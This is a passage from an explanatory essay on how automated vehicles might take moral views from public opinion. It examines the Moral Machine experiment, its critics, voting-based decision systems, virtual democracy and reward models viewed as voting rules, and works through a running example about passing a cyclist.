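A carmaker that wants to weight moral views by their popularity first has to find out what people think. The best-known attempt is the Moral Machine, a website that presented crash dilemmas to anyone who visited. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) report in *The Moral Machine experiment* that about 2.3 million people in 233 countries, dependencies and territories made 39.61 million decisions between June 2016 and December 2017.

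### How the Moral Machine worked

In each scenario, an automated vehicle's brakes have failed. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they think it should choose. Each group has one to five members from a cast of 20 characters, including a baby in a stroller, an elderly woman, a homeless person, a male executive, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

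A session has 13 scenarios. One is entirely random, and the other 12 test six factors, two scenarios each: humans or pets, more characters or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or less fit, and high or low social status. For age, gender and fitness, the website matches the groups character by character, so a female doctor on one side faces a male doctor on the other. For numbers, it puts the same group on both sides and adds up to four extra characters to one side. It also randomises which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. This gives about 26 million possible scenarios.

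Randomisation lets the researchers separate the factors. Young characters are no more likely than old ones to be passengers or to stand in the car's path, so if visitors spare the young more often, age must be the reason.

### What an effect of 0.49 means

For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated an average marginal component effect. This is the probability that visitors spare characters with a feature, minus the probability that they spare characters with the opposite feature, averaged over everything else that varies. For age, the effect is 0.49 in favour of the young. One group has to die, so if p is the probability of sparing the younger group, 1 − p is the probability of sparing the older one:

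p − (1 − p) = 0.49, so p = 0.745

Visitors spared the younger group about three times in four. They chose to let the car stay on course about 53% of the time, an effect of only 0.06.

An effect of 0.49 does not measure how many people care about age. Every visitor might lean towards the young, or 49% of visitors might always spare the younger group while the other 51% ignore age and so spare it half the time by chance. In the second case, the younger group would survive with probability 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.5 = 0.745, as before, so the effect would be the same even though most visitors thought age irrelevant.

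The effects also depend on how the website pairs the groups. Awad and colleagues explain in their supplementary material that the main results leave out scenarios with similar groups on both sides, such as young people against young people. If half the age scenarios were of this kind, young characters would survive 62.25% of the time and old ones 37.75%, so the effect would fall to about 0.245. The effects for gender, fitness, social status and species would also halve, those for legality, pedestrians and staying on course would rise, and the effect for numbers would not change. A carmaker should not copy these figures into a planner as weights, because a different questionnaire would have produced different figures from the same people.

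### What visitors preferred

The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors moderately preferred to spare people crossing legally, and also tended to favour women, fit people and people of high social status. They spared criminals less often than dogs. They were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a lone girl than a lone adult, and 16 points less likely to spare a cat.

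Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their nine effects were. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster combines Latin America with France and some territories with French ties. The clusters differed mostly in how strong their preferences were. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, which also had an unusually strong preference for sparing women. Among the 492,921 visitors whose personal details the researchers analysed, splitting people by age, gender, education, income, politics or religion never reversed a preference.

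### Self-selected visitors

Participants on the Moral Machine website were self-selected. About 70% of those who gave their details were men, and most were university-educated and in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues reply that their sample resembles the people most interested in automated vehicles and most likely to adopt them early. This is a poor defence, because a car endangers cyclists and pedestrians whether or not they would buy one.

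Reweighting is a better reply. The researchers grouped their American respondents by age, gender, income and education, and weighted each group by its share of the population in census data. This hardly changed the strongest effects, but it did alter the small one for sparing pedestrians over passengers. The method assumes that people who visit the Moral Machine think like others in the same group who don't, and the researchers tried it only for the United States.

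In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020), two critics of the Moral Machine experiment, put simpler versions of its choices to roughly representative samples of people in the United States and Britain. Their results were close to the Moral Machine's global results. The experiment's unrepresentative sample therefore probably did not produce its main findings, at least in those two countries.

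Even with a perfect sample from every country, researchers would have to decide how to weight countries to produce a single world opinion. In the Moral Machine's global figures, countries with many visitors, such as the United States, Russia and Germany, count for more. Counting countries equally would give Luxembourg as much influence as India, while counting by population would let the largest countries dominate. Awad and colleagues call each choice justifiable and open to criticism. Statistics can't settle the choice, because it depends on whose views should count and how much.

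### The option to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray mainly object that the Moral Machine never let people say that the car should ignore a feature such as sex or age. They randomly assigned participants to two versions of their survey, one that made them choose which group the car should kill and one that also let them choose to treat both groups equally. When forced to choose, 87.7% would save women over men. Among those who had the third option, 97.9% wanted the car to treat men and women equally, and about 80% wanted it to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every one of the eight questions except the one about saving more lives.

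In their reply, Awad and colleagues (2020) point out that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third. Bigman and Gray could equally have described the third option as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. In a second study, Bigman and Gray had used a blunter wording, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment fell by at least 16 percentage points on half the questions, so the wording mattered. But 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender, 88.8% fitness and 84.7% social status. Lawfulness was the exception, as 53.1% preferred to spare people who obey the law.

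In their reply, Awad and colleagues also argue that Moral Machine visitors could have ignored age by choosing on other grounds, and that if millions had done so, the effect for age would have vanished. The effect did not vanish, so the visitors did not behave as Bigman and Gray's participants said cars should. If 80% of visitors had ignored age, the effect could not have exceeded 0.20, even if everyone else had always spared the young. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may have inconsistent preferences that have yet to settle, which seems likely. Someone can think a car should ignore age and still save the child when made to choose between a child and a pensioner.

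After their 13 choices, visitors to the Moral Machine could also set a slider for each factor, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The final positions of 585,531 visitors' sliders showed clear preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For gender, fitness and social status, the most common position was the midpoint, although the same visitors' choices had favoured people of high status. But each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, which may have pulled the answers towards those choices.

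Support for saving more lives is largely consistent across these methods, but support for weighing gender, fitness or status is not. Support for weighing age remains in dispute. For all the personal features, Bigman and Gray's version is closer to the decision a legislature faces because it lets respondents choose to ignore the feature. A legislature can tell carmakers to do the same, as Germany's ethics commission recommended in 2017, and a survey without that option can't show whether the public wants it.

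### Certain deaths and small risks

The Moral Machine's scenarios assume that the car can identify everyone involved and predict exactly who will die. Awad and colleagues accept that this is technologically unrealistic, but say they needed it to keep the experiment manageable. The experiment already varied nine factors, and adding probabilities would have multiplied the number of scenarios again.

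The simplification also hides some moral views completely. In the cyclist example, the man who would protect whoever is most at risk prefers the Wide pass to the Close pass. In every Moral Machine dilemma, both options are certain to kill somebody, so the highest individual risk is 100% on each side and his principle gives him no reason to choose either. If he then saves the larger group as a tie-breaker, his answers are the same as those of someone who cares only about total harm. We therefore can't tell from forty million decisions of this kind how many people share his view, even though a trajectory planner has to choose between the two views whenever it passes a cyclist.

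In a manuscript of their paper, Awad and colleagues note that they measured preferences before automated vehicles faced such dilemmas on the road, and that people may think differently once there are identified victims.

### Prejudice in the answers

Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. They think the same caution should apply to the results on age, gender and status.

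Survey respondents in countries with more economic inequality showed a stronger preference for sparing people of high status. The preference for sparing women was weaker in countries where women have worse prospects of health and survival. An objective fitted to national averages could therefore protect women least in the countries where those prospects are already worst.

Awad and colleagues largely accept the point. They write that visitors would probably be unhappy if cars acted on the bias against low-status people. They wanted policymakers to know what the public thinks, partly so that policymakers could explain a decision to go against it, but they never proposed that policymakers should simply follow the results. They also hoped governments would hold their own consultations. This answers the criticism of the experiment, but not criticism of later uses of the data, such as training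 a voting system to choose for the public.

It is hard to tell which answers are prejudiced. A preference for sparing the young might reflect contempt for old people, or the belief that a child has more life to lose. The Moral Machine recorded people's choices but not their reasons, so its data can't be used to distinguish between these motives.

### Whether trolley cases bear on real vehicles

Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, doubts the surveys' assumption that dilemmas with two fatal outcomes can reveal something about driving. He argues that a car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful choice will seldom be in such a dilemma, and one moving too fast to avoid it will probably lack the control to choose whom it hits. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* uses vehicle dynamics to argue that the best response in all these cases is the best emergency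 stop the car can make, so the dilemma never arises.

Keeling is willing to assume that such cases never happen. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas that doesn't exist but still helps to predict how real gases behave. In one of his examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An automated vehicle can brake, in which case the crowd dies, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, which kills him but deflects him away from the crowd. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to kill the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks it is permitted to brake, so something besides the amount of harm must matter, perhaps the difference between killing people and letting them die. This challenges the view that a car should always cause the least total harm, regardless of how often such cases happen.

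Risk is a more serious difficulty. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids argue that reasoning about risk is categorically different from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling replies that trolley cases still help to decide what the car should value. He is right, but because everyone's fate in these cases is certain, they can't show how much it matters to share risk fairly. Suppose two manoeuvres have the same expected harm, but one puts all the risk on a single cyclist and the other splits it between two. Many people would think it fairer to split the risk. Keeling's model could include this by treating the way risk is shared as part of the outcome.

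Himmelreich also points out that answers to trolley cases suit software with explicit rules, whereas much driving software now learns from data. Keeling concedes that this defeats proposals to feed trolley cases into a crash algorithm. The philosopher Derek Leben has proposed such an algorithm, in which the car picks the action that gives the best odds to the person with the worst chance of survival. A car seldom has data on those odds, or even on how many people are involved. Keeling would instead use trolley cases to work out what makes an action right, and leave engineers to design software that meets that standard. The objection doesn't rule out this use, because engineers who train a model still have to decide what to reward.

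Himmelreich's remaining argument is political: trolley cases concern what one person should do, but a society with many moral views has to agree on how its cars will behave. Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez go further in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?* They argue that an individual faces a moral question when she asks how to treat other people's interests, while a community faces a political one when it asks what ends to pursue and how, so the rules for driving software are a political matter. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't make moral argument irrelevant. Keeling notes that laws against theft and murder rest partly on moral reasons, yet are widely accepted. A legislature could reasonably consider such reasons when deciding whether cars may put a cyclist at greater risk to save a passenger time.

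Trolley cases are useful for testing moral principles, so the claim that they are irrelevant is too strong. But this does little to support the Moral Machine. Keeling uses a single case to show that a principle is wrong, and the argument depends on the reasons behind the judgement. The Moral Machine counts judgements without collecting the reasons for them. Even its strongest results don't establish a principle. Keeling notes that most people would turn a trolley to kill one person instead of five, but would not let a surgeon kill one patient to give organs to five others. A preference for saving more lives in one kind of case therefore doesn't justify programming a car to do whatever saves the most.

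### Asking about ordinary driving

Himmelreich would rather study situations that cars meet constantly, such as approaching a crossing with poor visibility or turning left across oncoming traffic. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, use interactive graphics to study how cars distribute risk in regular traffic. They argue that simple rules such as "hitting the brakes" can't avoid the ethical questions. The cyclist example illustrates this, since Wait looks cautious but puts the car's occupant at more risk than either pass does.

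A survey could measure what the Moral Machine missed by asking people to compare the two passes and then changing the figures. Leave the traffic rules aside, and suppose a respondent gives weight w to the highest individual risk and 1 − w to the total. The Close pass scores 5 on both, so its weighted harm is 5 whatever w is. The Wide pass has a total of 7 and a highest figure of 3:

7 × (1 − w) + 3 × w = 7 − 4w

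The weighted harm of the Wide pass is below 5 only if w is more than one half. If the oncoming driver's figure falls from 3 to 2, the total drops to 6, the weighted harm becomes 6 − 3w, and the Wide pass is better for anyone whose w is more than one third. A respondent who chooses the Close pass at first and the Wide pass after the change must have a w between one third and one half. A few more questions would narrow the range.

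Respondents to such a survey would have to weigh risks of a few in ten million, which few people can judge intuitively, and their answers might change if the questionnaire gave injuries per year across a whole fleet instead. The survey would also need to reach enough cyclists. But the answers would at least concern a choice that cars make, in units a planner can use.

### Language models as respondents

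Because surveys are slow and costly, some researchers have tried using large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in place of human subjects. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested how closely they match the Moral Machine's results. He gave up to 10,000 scenarios to each of 75 model configurations, calculated the same nine effects for each, and measured the distance from the human effects:

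D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Here m₁ is the model's effect for the first factor and h₁ is the human effect. Larger models were closer to the human figures, by about 21% on average for a tenfold increase in parameters, the numbers set by training. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model roughly a thousand times larger. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to the human figures, especially the smaller ones.

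Takemoto describes this as better alignment with human moral preferences, but the distance depends on what the Moral Machine measured. A model that matched the human average on eight factors and ignored age entirely would have a distance of 0.49, solely because it ignored age, as about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted. A model that refuses to favour executives over homeless people also scores worse, even though the visitors themselves set their sliders to equal treatment. Takemoto acknowledges that the human data come mainly from Western countries and that nobody has shown that a smaller distance means better judgement in practice.

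A close match would also be weak evidence of how the model reached its answers. The main findings are famous, and a model could have learned from articles that people prefer to save humans, larger groups and the young. Takemoto thinks models are unlikely to have memorised the scenarios, because there are so many, but a model could have learned these preferences without doing so.

A developer can also change a model's answers through training. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o on small sets of invented examples from economic games. They trained one version to pursue its own interest, and the other to balance self-interest against what would be right if everyone did it. On dilemmas about automated vehicles, both versions' answers favored saving more lives. But the self-interested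 version's answers showed less willingness to buy such a car when family members would be at risk, a conflict that also appears in surveys of human buyers, while the moral version's answer did not change. Both versions' answers followed from the researchers' choice of training, so they are not evidence of what the public wants.

Even a model that matched the average perfectly would not represent the people whose answers were averaged. A mild shared preference and a deep split can produce the same effect for age, so the model would score the same in both cases, though a government would find it much harder to choose a rule that the divided public could accept. A carmaker could still use a model to test a questionnaire about the cyclist example for confusing questions, but it could not tell whether the model's choices resembled anyone's until people had answered the questionnaire too.

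## Combining many people's judgements by voting

A carmaker that asks many people about the same manoeuvre needs a rule for turning their answers into one decision. Social choice theory is the formal study of such rules. Reasonable rules can lead to different decisions from the same answers, so choosing a rule is also a value judgement.

### A hundred voters and one cyclist

Suppose 100 people vote on the cyclist example. Of these, 45 want the car to minimize total harm, 35 want it to protect the person most at risk, and 20 want it to follow the rules.

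Under plurality voting, everyone names a first choice and the option with the most votes wins. Close pass wins with 45 votes, ahead of Wide pass with 35 and Wait with 20. Yet 55 of the 100 voters rank Close pass last or tied for last.

In head-to-head voting, Wait beats Close pass by 55 to 45, because the rule-keepers and the people who favour Wide pass both prefer it. It also beats Wide pass by 65 to 35. So Wait wins, although the fewest people rank it first. Wait also wins under Borda scoring.

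These numbers are the engineer's sums from the credence case multiplied by 100, but they count people instead of measuring her confidence. Unlike theories, people can vote tactically. Under plurality, the 35 people who favour Wide pass can see that Close pass, their last choice, will win. If they all vote for Wait instead, Wait wins by 55 to 45.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting rules elect three different winners. It also sets out Arrow's theorem. Suppose a rule must produce a consistent ranking of three or more options whatever the voters think, rank A above B if everyone does, and rank A against B using only people's views on those two. Arrow proved that only dictatorships, in which one person's strict preferences always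 prevail, meet all these conditions. Every democratic rule therefore gives up at least one condition, usually the last.

### A voting system built from the Moral Machine

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used Moral Machine data to build a four-step system that chooses what a car does when a crash is unavoidable. They intended it only for cases where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law doesn't settle what to do.

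The first step is to collect choices between pairs of outcomes. The researchers used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors to the website, or about 14 each. They described each outcome with 23 numerical features. One is whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and another is whether they are crossing legally. Twenty more are how many victims belong to each character type, such as female doctors or dogs, and the last is the total number of victims.

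The second step fits a model of each voter's preferences. The model gives the voter a weight for each feature and scores an outcome x by adding up the weighted features:

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₃x₂₃

People don't always answer consistently, so the model treats the utility a voter acts on as a random draw from a bell curve centred on u(x), with a variance of one half. The probability that the voter prefers x to another outcome z is Φ(u(x) − u(z)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 50% if u(x) and u(z) are equal, 84% if u(x) is higher by 1, and 98% if it is higher by 2. The software searches for the weights that make the voter's answers most probable.

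In the third step, the researchers combined the models of all 1.3 million voters into one summary model by averaging each weight. They wanted the summary to reproduce the voters' rankings as closely as possible, but had no straightforward way to compute that. They proved instead that the average comes closest to the voters' mean utilities.

In the fourth step, the car faces several possible outcomes and applies a voting rule to the preferences that the summary model implies. Doing this directly would be slow, since ten outcomes can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways. The researchers avoid this with an idea they call swap-dominance. Option A swap-dominates option B if every ranking that puts A above B has at least as much support as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. For example, the order A, C, B must have at least as many supporters as B, C, A.

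Swap-dominance is a demanding condition, and almost any sensible voting rule respects it. If A swap-dominates B, a rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking cannot elect B without also electing A, at least as a tie. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that in their summary model, the option with the highest average utility swap-dominates every other. Plurality, Borda scoring and the common head-to-head rules would therefore all accept it as a winner, so the car only has to compute one weighted sum per option and choose the option with the highest. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) builds on this approach and uses notions of dominance to state the conditions a good voting rule for such systems should satisfy.

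The method also has a property called stability, which means that removing losing options never changes the winner. Each option's score depends only on its own features, so adding Very close pass could not change the winner from Wait to Close pass, as it did under plain Borda scoring.

### Where the disagreement goes

The summary model makes all the voting rules agree in this system, even though they disagree about the cyclist. Among the 100 cyclist voters, no option swap-dominates both of the others. Suppose the 20 rule-keepers break their tie between the passes evenly. Then 10 people rank the options Wait, Close pass, Wide pass, while 45 rank them with the first two swapped, so Wait doesn't swap-dominate Close pass. Close pass doesn't swap-dominate Wait either, because 10 people rank the options Wait, Wide pass, Close pass, and nobody ranks them in the reverse order.

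If the third step uses total harm, highest individual risk and broken rules as the features, averaging these voters' weights gives 0.45 for total harm, 0.35 for highest individual risk and 0.20k for each broken rule. This matches the engineer's expected choiceworthiness, with shares of voters replacing credences.

| Rule | Wait | Close pass | Wide pass | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, first choices | 20 | 45 | 35 | Close pass |
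| Head-to-head contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 | Wait |
| Borda scoring | 120 | 100 | 80 | Wait |
| Averaged weights, k = 0 | −4.1 | −4.0 | −4.2 | Close pass |
| Averaged weights, k = 1 | −4.1 | −4.2 | −4.4 | Wait |

When k is 1, plurality voting selects Close pass if it counts the voters' own preferences, but Wait if it counts the preferences implied by the summary. Because the averaging determines the result before the "vote" takes place, the system is better described as a weighted average of utilities than as an election.

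Averaging utilities also gives more influence to voters who answer more consistently, because their fitted weights are larger. The same problem affected groups in the Dutch transport study. It is worse here, with individual voters, because each gives only about 14 answers to fit 23 weights. Some set of weights will usually fit all of a voter's answers, and doubling those weights fits them even better, so no size of weights fits best. The voter's influence then depends on how the software limits the fitting, which has nothing to do with ethics.

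### What the accuracy figures show

The researchers tested the second and third steps separately. For the second, they invented 20 voters with known weights on 10 features, generated answers from those weights, and then fitted new weights to the answers. They compared the Borda winner among five options under the true weights with the winner under the fitted weights. The winners matched 84.3% of the time with 30 answers per voter and 92.4% with 100. With 20 features and 30 answers per voter, they matched 74.6% of the time. That setup is closer to the Moral Machine's but still has twice as many answers per voter.

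They tested the third step on the real data with 3,000 dilemmas. The summary model chose the same option as Borda scoring over the individual voter models in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten.

These last figures are high, but both sides of the comparison come from the fitted models. They show that averaging loses little once the models exist, not whether the models resemble the voters. Noothigattu and colleagues say they couldn't test this, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen together. They expect much of the error in individual models to cancel out, and report that later work improved predictions by assuming that voters' weights come from a common distribution. But errors cancel only if they point in different directions. Every voter's model is a weighted sum of the same 23 features, so anything this leaves out is missing for everyone.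 For instance, weights on each person's risk can't express the principle of protecting whoever is most at risk, because that person changes from one option to the next.

Even if the system predicted people's judgements perfectly, its decisions might not be ethical. Noothigattu and colleagues call the decisions "credible", and *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that they never equate a credible decision with an ethical one. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) asks how anyone would know that the chosen option was moral. Checking it against the Moral Machine would be circular, because the system's weights come from the Moral Machine. A majority's weights can also be bad for a minority, which is the concern behind *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023).

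The researchers present the system as a proof of concept. They accept that features such as gender may not belong in it, and that it leaves out probabilities and degrees of harm. They plan to add legal and ethical principles over time and use the public's choice only where those principles don't settle the decision. This order of priority is sensible, but somebody still has to decide which principles come first.

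### Letting models of people vote

Another approach, virtual democracy, keeps the individual models and has them vote on each decision. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) explains that Noothigattu's team added the summary because a car could not consult 1.3 million models in a split second. That reason looks weak now. Scoring ten options for 1.3 million voters takes about 300 million multiplications, and the computers in automated vehicles can do trillions of operations a second. A carmaker could also poll only a few thousand of the models, or run the votes in advance for common manoeuvres.

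Without the summary, the choice of voting rule matters again, and Kahng and colleagues treat it as a statistical problem. The models will sometimes predict voters' rankings incorrectly, so a good rule should usually give the same result from the predicted rankings as from the true ones. The researchers describe the errors with the Mallows model, in which the probability of predicting a given ranking is proportional to φᵈ, where d is the number of pairs the prediction puts in the wrong order. The parameter φ ranges from near 0 for accurate models to 1 for random guessing. Swapping two neighbouring options is therefore much more likely than reversing a whole ranking.

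They proved that Borda scoring withstands such errors. If one option's true average score is far enough ahead of another's, the chance that the predicted scores reverse their order shrinks exponentially with the number of voters. They also proved that a large family of rules based on head-to-head majorities lacks this protection. Unless the models are perfect, there are elections with clear majorities in which these rules will very probably put two options in the wrong order.

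A small example shows why. Suppose 55 people rank the options Wait, Close pass, Wide pass, and 45 rank them Close pass, Wide pass, Wait. Wait beats Close pass by 55 to 45. Let φ be 0.25, so that a model reverses neighbouring options 20% of the time and options two places apart about 9% of the time. Wait and Close pass are neighbours in the first group's ranking, so the model wrongly gives 11 of that group's 55 votes to Close pass. They are two places apart in the second group's ranking, so it wrongly gives only about 4 of that group's 45 votes to Wait. The predicted result is about 52 to 48 for Close pass. More voters would make this mistake more certain, because the errors favour Close pass.

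Borda scoring puts Close pass ahead of Wait by 145 to 110 with the true rankings and by about 132 to 107 with the predicted ones, so the prediction errors don't change the result. But the majority never preferred Close pass, and a car that always waited, whatever anyone said, would be unaffected by prediction errors too. The stable result is therefore a reason to use Borda scoring only for someone who already thinks it is a fair rule.

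Kahng and colleagues also simulated elections with 100 voters and 40 options. When φ was 0.3 or lower, Borda scoring never put a pair in the wrong order. At higher values, it mostly misordered options with nearly equal scores. All of these results assume that the models make their errors independently. If every model lacked a feature for the highest individual risk, Borda scoring would not correct the resulting errors.

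### Stakeholders who check their own models

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) reports the most careful trial of virtual democracy so far. The researchers worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. The charity's staff decided who got each donation, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. Spreading the food more evenly might mean longer drives for volunteers. The 23 participants were donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and staff.

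Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. The researchers fitted a model to the answers, much as Noothigattu's team had done. Participants who continued then wrote a second model themselves, a scoring rule that gave points for factors such as travel time, poverty and weeks since the last donation. Thirteen of them later answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain the first model. Finally, they saw both models as unlabelled graphs, went through the cases where the models disagreed, and chose the one that better represented their beliefs.

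Of the 15 people who reached this stage, ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own rules. Lee and colleagues found that the fitted models predicted between 56% and 94% of a person's answers to 50 new questions. One participant preferred his own rules even though they predicted 76% of his answers and the fitted model predicted 90%. He thought policy should come from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case answers. A staff member gave priority to travel time when comparing organisations but to poverty and income when writing rules, and decided that the comparisons better reflected what mattered in practice. Neither method simply recorded a view that the person already had. The Moral Machine used only comparisons, and its visitors had no chance to reject the model fitted to their answers.

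The participants also discussed how much each group's vote should count, and all but one thought it should depend on the group's role. On average they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. The system then combined the models' rankings using Borda scoring. The researchers tested it on 1,760 past donations. Inequality between recipients was 42 on the Gini index (from 0, perfect equality, to 100), compared with 68 for the staff's own decisions. The median trip was also slightly shorter, at 5.5 miles instead of 6.15, so the feared trade-off did not appear.

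This is good evidence that ordinary people can build and correct a model of their own views, but weaker evidence that the same method would work for cars. The participants knew the service well, the system took about five seconds per donation, and a dispatcher chose from its top twelve suggestions. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for the people who ate the food, who took no part themselves. A carmaker could still use the checking stage, by showing a panel of road users how their fitted models would pass a cyclist and asking whether they agree. Speed would not matter, because this would happen long before any car was on the road.

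### Voting rules hidden in AI training

Many AI developers combine people's judgements without holding a vote. To train a chatbot, they commonly ask people which of two responses is better, fit a reward model that scores responses, and train the chatbot to score highly. Conitzer and colleagues argue that when people disagree, this process already aggregates their preferences, but in an opaque way. They want developers to use social choice theory to decide who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it.

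One of their proposals is to have a jury rank the responses instead of a single person, and to combine the rankings by a stated rule before fitting the reward model. Another is to model individuals, simulate a representative population and combine the simulated ratings, which is close to virtual democracy. They also suggest that the voters could be ethical principles instead of people, much as each theory has a share of the vote in the engineer's Borda calculation.

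The choice of rule affects whether people have a reason to answer honestly. In one of their examples, three people rate a response from 0 to 10. Two give it 6, and the third thinks it deserves 3. If the developer takes the average, the third person can lower the result from 5 to 4 by answering 0. If the developer takes the median, the result is 6 either way, so the third person gains nothing by exaggerating. A carmaker asking people to rate the acceptability of a close pass could use the median for the same reason, but it would then ignore how strongly the minority objects.

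Conitzer and colleagues expect a more principled method of combining judgements to be fairer, to give more accurate answers about facts, and to win broader support. Their position paper doesn't test these claims. Greater accuracy about facts also helps less with a car's objective, because much of the disagreement over the cyclist remains even when everyone accepts the same risk figures. Their best argument is that judgements get combined anyway, and people can object to the rule used only if they know what it is.

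Later work has identified some of the hidden rules. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey results showing that standard reward models behave like Borda scoring. With unlimited data and complete freedom in scoring each response, the best-fitting reward r satisfies

share of comparisons that y wins = average over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

where σ converts a gap in reward into a probability. The right-hand side rises with r(y), so the responses that win the largest share of comparisons get the highest rewards. That share is the Borda score on a different scale. However, developers often replace a split vote on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting the model. Halpern and colleagues explain that this changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win.

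The difference could affect how a car drives. Suppose a carmaker trained a reward model on comparisons by the 55 and 45 people in the earlier example. If it kept the split votes, Close pass would win 72.5% of its comparisons and Wait 55%, so the car would make the Close pass. If it first replaced each split with the majority's choice, Wait would win both its contests and the car would wait. An engineer might see this replacement as cleaning the data, without realising that it changes the voting rule.

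The survey also covers the problem of near-duplicates, which reward models inherit from Borda scoring. It cites a proposed standard under which adding a near-copy of a response should barely change the rewards of unrelated ones. It also warns that strong optimisation can turn a small gap in reward into a large change in behaviour. A trajectory planner is an extreme case, since it always takes the top-scoring path, however narrow the lead. Some newer methods avoid the single score by training directly on pairwise preferences. Other work, including *Representative Social Choice* (2024), studies how far conclusions drawn from a sample extend to a whole population. A carmaker must generalise from a sample of manoeuvres as well as a sample of people, because it can't ask everyone about every manoeuvre.

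### Compromise through arguments and shared rules

Voting takes people's rankings as fixed. Some researchers instead give the machine people's reasons or rules and look for something everyone can accept. Liao, Pardo, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2023) propose the Jiminy Advisor, a component that represents the views of each stakeholder, such as the manufacturer, the user and the legal authorities, as a set of norms. When these conflict, it first checks whether the stakeholders' arguments already settle the matter, since one argument may defeat another. If they don't, it pools the norms, in case one stakeholder's knowledge resolves another's dilemma. If that also fails, it applies rules about whose view takes priority in the circumstances.

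In the cyclist example, suppose the legal authority's norms include an exception that lets vehicles cross a solid line to pass a very slow cyclist. The rule-keepers would then no longer object to Wide pass. If waiting were impossible, Close pass would have won a vote between the two passes by 45 to 35 before the exception was known, with the rule-keepers indifferent. Now Wide pass wins by 55 to 45. A poll taken without that information would have recorded a preference based on a misunderstanding of the law. But people can't settle by argument how many extra injuries are worth accepting to protect the person most at risk. The Jiminy Advisor resolves disputes like that with its priority rules, so whoever writes those rules decides the outcome.

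Ozaki, Rehman and Slavkovik (2024) consider stakeholders who give a device conflicting if-then rules, and define a "middle ground" between those rules. They prove that a middle ground always exists if the rules meet three conditions on their form, and give an efficient algorithm for finding it. They tested the algorithm on conflicting rules for different countries, drawn from Moral Machine data. Unlike 23 averaged weights, the output is a set of rules that a regulator or a cyclist could read and dispute. The method's main weakness for driving is that if-then rules handle gradual trade-offs badly. A rule can require the car to wait when an oncoming vehicle is within a certain distance, but someone still has to choose the distance.

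## Where averaging preferences goes wrong

A carmaker can consult thousands of people, combine their answers correctly and still get an objective that few of them would accept. Some causes are mistakes an engineer can fix, but others follow from the attempt to turn many views into one.

### A compromise that nobody wants

Suppose half the people a carmaker consults are rule-keepers, who want the car to wait behind the cyclist. The other half want to protect the person most at risk, so they favour the Wide pass. Waiting means no sideways shift and the Wide pass means moving over two metres, so the average is one metre, which is the Close pass. The rule-keepers rank the Close pass joint last, and the other half rank it last.

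An engineer could make this mistake without deciding to average. The mean is the value with the smallest total squared distance from the answers, so software trained to minimise squared error against everyone's preferred path would learn to drive one metre out.

The remedy is to average people's scores for each option instead of the paths themselves. With the scores from the engineer's table and equal weights for these two views, Wait gets −2, Close pass gets −2.5 − 0.5k and Wide pass gets −1.5 − 0.5k. Close pass can't win at any value of k, because everyone here prefers Wait to it and averaging scores always preserves a unanimous preference.

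### Majorities that win every time

Averaging scores doesn't protect a minority. Suppose 60 people prefer the Close pass, 40 prefer the Wide pass, and a fleet faces the same choice 1,000 times. If the carmaker holds a vote each time, the fleet makes the Close pass all 1,000 times.

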